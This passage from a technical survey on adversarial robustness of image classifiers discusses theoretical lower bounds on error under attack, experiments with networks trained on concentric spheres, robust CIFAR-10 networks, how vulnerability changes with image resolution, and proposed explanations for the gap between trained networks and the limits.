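Unlike the searches for sets that expand little, this method gives an upper limit on robustness. It also covers classifiers that make no ordinary errors, about which h gives no information. In the two-Gaussian example, if an input's label is the cluster that produced it, the minimum error under attack at ε = 1 is Φ(−2), or 2.3%. The 19.5% figure from concentration is far higher because it applies only to classifiers that already err on 5% of inputs.

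Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 training images from each of two classes, such as the digits 3 and 7 on MNIST or cats and horses on CIFAR-10. Under ℓ2, networks trained on attacked images had higher error than the minimum, and the gap grew with ε. Training stopped converging beyond ε = 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. But the perturbation that would reduce every classifier to guessing is much larger on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets.

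Under ℓ∞, the minimum error on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST was zero at almost every ε but jumped to one half at ε = 0.5, where an adversary can turn every image the same uniform grey. On CIFAR-10 it stayed at zero up to ε = 0.2, more than six times the customary 8/255. Prescott and colleagues therefore regard the bound as uninformative beyond ℓ2. But it does show that overlap between the classes cannot explain a network's errors on the sampled images at 8/255, because no cat in the sample is close enough to a horse for an adversary to make the two identical.

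### More than two classes

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to any number of classes. With three or more classes, considering pairs of images is no longer enough. Suppose three equally likely images, each from a different class, lie at the corners of a triangle whose sides all have ℓ2 length 2. An adversary can move any two of them to a common point once ε reaches 1, but can move all three to a common point only once ε reaches about 1.15.

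For each image, let q be the probability that the classifier labels it correctly under the worst permitted perturbation. When images from different classes can be perturbed to the same point, their values of q add up to at most 1, because the classifier's probabilities at that point add up to 1. Dai and colleagues use a linear program to maximise the average q under these constraints. The minimum error is 1 minus the maximum average q.

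In the triangle, the pairwise constraints allow q = 1/2 for every image, so the minimum error is 50%. It rises to 67% if all three images can be perturbed to the same point. To achieve 50%, the classifier must answer at random, since a deterministic one can be right about only one of the three images. With two classes, random answers don't help. Under ℓ∞, the three images cannot overlap in pairs without all sharing a point, because boxes with parallel sides that overlap in pairs always have a point in common.

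The number of groups that can meet grows very quickly with ε. Leaving out the larger groups removes constraints, which can only lower the computed minimum, so the result is still a valid lower bound on the error. On the full CIFAR-10 training set with ℓ2 and ε = 3, adding about 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four did not change the result. At ε = 4 the computation took about three minutes with pairs alone and nearly three hours with groups of three. With groups of four it did not finish within a day.

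The result depends on the number of images used. These are Dai and colleagues' minimum errors under ℓ2 for the digits 1, 4 and 7.

| ε | All training images | 1,000 training images per class | 1,000 test images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45% | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| 2.5 | 2.60% | 1.93% | 1.49% |
| 3 | 10.98% | 8.77% | 7.73% |
| 3.5 | 25.87% | 22.83% | 21.81% |

The minimum rises with the number of images because a larger sample contains more near neighbours from different classes. A minimum computed from a sample is therefore, on average, too low for the whole distribution. At the usual perturbation sizes, though, the typical distance between classes is well above the distance at which two images conflict. The average ℓ2 distance from a CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest one of another class ranges from 8.2 for deer to 10.9 for trucks, while a conflict at ε = 0.5 requires a distance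 of at most 1.

The high values on MNIST need caution for a different reason. At ε = 3, the minimum error is highest for the digit pairs 4 and 9, and 7 and 9. An image halfway between a 4 and a 9 may be a fair example of either digit. The corrupted-instance definition counts an unavoidable error for such an image, but under the error-region definition the classifier may be right.

Trained networks have a far higher error under attack than the minimum. Dai and colleagues used TRADES, a method that trains networks on attacked images, on CIFAR-10 pictures of planes, birds and ships. At a perturbation size where the minimum error is close to zero, the networks' error was never much below 60%, and guessing gives 67%. Larger networks helped only at ε = 1, the smallest size tested. Leaving out the images that even the best classifier cannot reliably get right raised the error at ε = 3 from 57% to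 64%.

The researchers measured these errors on the training images, so a failure to generalise to new images cannot explain the gap. They suggest that either the networks cannot represent a good enough classifier or training does not find one.

*An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) develops algorithms tailored to the problem and runs them under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Groups of two and groups of up to three gave nearly identical results when the minimum error was below 30%. The experiments used only 100 images from each of the ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, so they are better evidence about the algorithms than about the limits for those datasets.

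All these bounds are on the error rate, but most networks learn by minimising cross-entropy, the average of −log q. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) derives the corresponding minimum for cross-entropy and several other losses. The constraints on q are the same, but the best classifier can be different. Suppose two conflicting images have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. To minimise errors, a classifier should give the first image's label a probability of 1, for an error of 40%. To minimise cross-entropy, it should give the two labels probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, for a loss of 0.67. Giving the first label a probability of 1 would make the cross-entropy infinite.

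## The error regions of trained classifiers

The concentration function gives the lowest possible adversarial risk at a given error rate, but a trained classifier's risk can be far higher. The two concentric spheres are a good first case for comparing a trained classifier with the optimum, because the sphere theorem gives the greatest possible average distance to an error at each error rate.

### Networks trained on the spheres

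Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million random points from two spheres in 500 dimensions. The network correctly classified all 20 million new test points, 10 million from each sphere.

A search for errors that random sampling had missed started from a random point and moved it in small steps, each in the direction that most increased the network's loss. After every step, the search rescaled the point to its original length, so it stayed on its sphere and kept its true label. The search found errors close to typical points, at an average distance of 0.18 on the inner sphere.

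The researchers also trained 60 smaller and larger networks with three architectures: the two-layer network, an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters, and a simple "quadratic" network. The training sets ranged from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. For every network with an error rate high enough to estimate from a million random points, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the greatest possible for that rate. A few networks appeared to do slightly better than the theorem allows, probably because the search sometimes misses the nearest error.

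Being close to the optimal distance is a weaker result than it sounds, because distance depends so little on the error rate. The following calculation for the first network is not in the paper. The network made no errors on 10 million points from the inner sphere, so its error rate there is below about 3 in 10 million, with 95% confidence. A cap of that size would be 0.22 away on average, so the network's average distance of 0.18 is at most about 80% of the best possible. But a cap at a distance of 0.18 would contain about 1 point in 35,000 and would have produced nearly 300 errors in the test. The network's error region is therefore at least roughly a hundred times smaller than that cap.

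The quadratic network shows how a classifier can be very accurate and still have errors nearby. It rotates the input, computes a weighted sum of the 500 squared coordinates, and compares the sum with 1. It classifies every point correctly exactly when all the weights lie between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. The network learned a perfect solution with unlimited training data, but with a million training points, most of its weights were outside this range. The paper gives 325 wrong weights in one place and 394 in another, with estimated error rates of 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹¹ respectively. A random point's length is spread almost evenly over all 500 directions, so the wrong weights average out. An attacker can shift the length into the directions where the weights are wrong.

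Gilmer and colleagues also started the quadratic network at a solution with no errors and continued training. The average loss fell, but within 1,000 steps the search could find errors. The loss rewards confident answers on typical points, and minimising it moved the network away from the error-free solution.

### A small error region in a bad place

All directions on the sphere are alike, so the distance from a typical point to a cap depends on the cap's size and not on where it lies. On MNIST, the position of the error region affects this distance far more than its size does. Gilmer and colleagues' half space across a direction of little variation is a hundred times smaller than their half space across the direction of greatest variation, but almost 80 times closer to a typical image (0.084 against 6.59). The ordinary network, at 1.3, falls between them. If the images were Gaussian, the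 distance to a small half space would be about −Φ⁻¹(μ(E)) times the standard deviation of the images in the direction of w. Reducing μ(E) from 1% to 0.01% raises −Φ⁻¹(μ(E)) only from 2.33 to 3.72, so the standard deviation would have to be about 125 times smaller in the direction of little variation to account for the two distances.

A classifier that made errors in both half spaces would have an error rate of at most 1.01%, but its average distance to an error would be at most 0.084. On a test set of 10,000 images, the smaller half space would add only about one error.

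Concentration does not force a classifier to have an error region of this kind, since the larger half space alone avoids the problem. But ordinary training does little to prevent one. The training images hardly vary in some directions, such as the brightness of a corner pixel that is almost always black, so they provide little information about how the network should respond to changes in those directions.

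### Errors in random noise

If the error region is a half-space, the ℓ2 distance from a clean image to the nearest error is −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where μ is the share of noisy copies of the image that the classifier gets wrong. When μ is 1%, the distance is 2.33σ. Ford and colleagues tested how well this formula predicts the distance for trained networks.

For each test image, the researchers looked for the noise level σ at which 1% of the noisy copies were misclassified, then used an attack to find the nearest error. They tested ordinary networks and networks trained on noisy images on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, they also tested a network trained on attacked images. Most images fell close to the half-space prediction. The network trained on attacked images departed from it the most, and its nearest errors were farther away than predicted.

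The prediction can fail for a particular image. An ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the copies of a panda photograph with added noise of σ = 0.08 as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack that allowed any wrong label found an error at 0.024. A very small part of the error region can be ten times closer to the image than the part that random noise usually reaches.

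Ford and colleagues also attacked the noisy copies. For the five networks they tested, the median distance from a copy to an error was close to the upper limit set by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Training on attacked images increased this distance mainly by reducing the error rate in noise.

The inequality relies on concentration of the noise around one image, not of the dataset. The noise varies equally in every direction, and the inequality would be the same if the dataset consisted of a single photograph. It also requires the classifier to mislabel some noisy copies of the image, which errors on clean photographs do not imply. A classifier could mislabel 5% of photographs and still correctly label every noisy copy of the other 95%, and the inequality would then give no bound for those copies. The low estimates of h for CIFAR-10 are therefore compatible with Ford and colleagues'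 results.

These results mean that explaining why errors are so close to clean images requires explaining why networks misclassify noisy ones. Training on noisy images does not eliminate these errors. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with noise of σ = 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

Robustness to small perturbations does not guarantee robustness to noise. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network resists ℓ∞ attacks, but its accuracy in Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The robust network appears to round pixels towards black or white, so its boundary is far from flat at this scale.

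### Robust networks and the estimated limits

In 2019, Mahloujifar and colleagues compared their estimates with the best robust networks of the time. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues' network failed on 10.70% of images under attack, while the rectangle method found an error region of similar size that expanded to 8.28%. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that the network was close to the intrinsic limit. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the figures were 52.96% and 29.21%. On MNIST under ℓ2 with ε = 1.5, another network failed on 20%, while the best set found expanded to 2.12%.

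For MNIST under ℓ∞, the half-space search found a region of 1.25% that expanded to only 1.75%. The network had seemed nearly optimal only because the earlier estimate was loose. The 29.21% estimate for CIFAR-10 is probably much too high as well. By the Gaussian formula for a single coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.25, a region of 12.7% could expand to as little as 15.5%.

The MNIST comparison has a further problem, because a perturbation of 0.3 can change the true label of about a fifth of the digits. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) found in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that robust networks assign the new human label to these changed digits less than 5% of the time. These mismatches are errors under the error-region definition, so the adversarial risk of such networks may be around 20% or more.

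Robust networks for CIFAR-10 have improved a great deal since 2019. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a network that classified 93.68% of clean test images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that RobustBench uses. A later network may have passed this record.

A useful comparison is the ordinary network that Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tested in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, which had 94.78% clean accuracy. Its error rate of 5.22% is, by coincidence, the same as the probability of the best half space found for CIFAR-10.

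| Error region on CIFAR-10 | Probability | Within 8/255 of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Best half space found | 5.22% | 6.28% |
| Network of Bartoldson and colleagues | 6.32% | 26.29% |
| Network of Mądry and colleagues | 12.70% | 52.96% |
| Ordinary network | 5.22% | 100% |

(For the networks, the last column gives the share of images that they misclassified under attack.)

The error rate does not determine the adversarial risk. The ordinary network has the same error rate as the half space, but attacks succeeded on all its images. Mądry and colleagues' network makes more than twice as many errors on unperturbed images but is far more robust. Robust training tends to increase the error rate. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that the clean accuracy of robust networks is 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points below that of ordinary networks with the same architecture.

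By the same Gaussian formula, a half space with 6.32% of the probability would expand to about 8%. The best network's failures cover 26.29%, about 18 points more. Its robustness of 73.71% is 8 points below even the label-aware estimate of about 82%, which is a lower bound on the limit for classifiers with 8% error.

Some of these failures may not be errors. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their team the 2,629 attacked images that their network got wrong. On average, the three labelled about 64% of them correctly, about 25 percentage points less than on the originals. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. For 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong label, which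 suggests that the attack had turned the picture into one of another class.

Even at 8/255, attacks on a very robust network can change what people see. The invalid images are 7.3% of the test set. Removing them all from the network's failures leaves failures on about 19% of the test set, about 11 points more than for the half space. The true difference may be larger, because an attacker might have found a valid error near some of those images.

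Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human accuracy on the whole attacked test set at about 90%, assuming that people would correctly label every image the network got right. The attacks targeted the network, so this figure does not measure human robustness, and an attack designed to fool people might lower it.

### Images of higher resolution

The theorems predict that vulnerability grows with dimension, but MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are tiny. In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the prediction by shrinking the same images to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. They used three collections: vegetable seeds (VegSeed), dishes of food (Food-30) and pictures from ten AI image generators (ResynthDB), where the task was to identify the generator. Combining the four widths and three collections with four architectures and four training or defence methods gave 192 networks.

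For each network, the researchers searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled it on each correctly classified image. They recorded the mean squared change per coordinate that was enough to fool the network on 90% of these images. The table gives this value for the most robust network at the smallest and largest widths. The ℓ2 lengths follow from the mean squared changes and the number of coordinates, and the paper does not report them.

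| Collection | Mean squared change, 64 pixels | Mean squared change, 400 pixels | ℓ2 length, 64 pixels | ℓ2 length, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.93 | 1.2 |

The change needed per coordinate falls by a factor of about 6 to more than 20 as resolution increases, so larger images are easier to attack with changes that are hard to see. The total ℓ2 length of the perturbation rises in all three collections, but the length of the images grows about sixfold, so the perturbations shrink relative to the images. Whether the networks become more or less robust with resolution therefore depends on the measure.

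This pattern resembles the cube theorem's result that a perturbation of constant length is enough in any dimension, but the researchers estimated that each class occupies far too little volume for the theorem to apply. For VegSeed images 32 pixels wide, their average estimate implies a box with about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube's volume, and this share falls further as resolution increases.

Higher resolution also does not by itself make the networks' growing fragility unavoidable. As with Shafahi and colleagues' enlarged digits, a classifier could average neighbouring pixels and then apply the network for small images, which would let it withstand at least as large a change per coordinate as that network does. It would probably lose some accuracy, since the networks for larger images tended to be more accurate. The paper does not test such a classifier, and it leaves open whether the growing fragility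 comes from geometry, the data or the networks.

Forcing a particular wrong label was only moderately harder than causing any error. On average, it took 2.2 to 3.9 times the mean squared change, which makes the perturbation about 1.5 to 2 times as large in ℓ2 norm. For these networks, almost any image is close to the region of inputs assigned to almost any class.

### Explanations for the remaining gap

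Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric account of why every class is so close. They define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class, such as cats, as the set of all inputs it assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they start from random noise and change it until the network's confidence in the class exceeds 90%. They then estimate how many directions the samples vary in.

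For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the set extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real images of one class vary mainly in about 10. A set that extends in nearly every direction is likely to pass close to any given image. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had sets of lower dimension, down to about 250 for the most robust. A few samples from these networks looked like recognisable animals, but most samples looked like noise.

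The correlation is real, but high dimension may not be a separate cause. The random noise at the start of each search already varies in all 3,072 directions. If a tiny change makes the network confident, the samples keep almost all of that variation. A high measured dimension may therefore partly result from the short distance it is supposed to explain.

Other explanations, which are compatible with one another, concern what networks learn and how. One is that networks rely on non-robust features, patterns that help to predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Salvatore and colleagues list this 2019 theory among the existing accounts. Another is a shortage of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues found that robustness kept improving with more generated images and larger networks, but so slowly that matching their figure for humans would take about 10³⁰ operations, or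 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs. It may also be computationally infeasible to find a robust classifier, even where one exists. Finally, training may favour fragile classifiers over robust ones that fit the data equally well, a tendency called implicit bias. The quadratic network that training moved away from a perfect solution is a small example. Zhao (2026) covers both computational lower bounds and implicit bias in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a survey of deep learning theory, and stresses that each theory holds only under its own assumptions.
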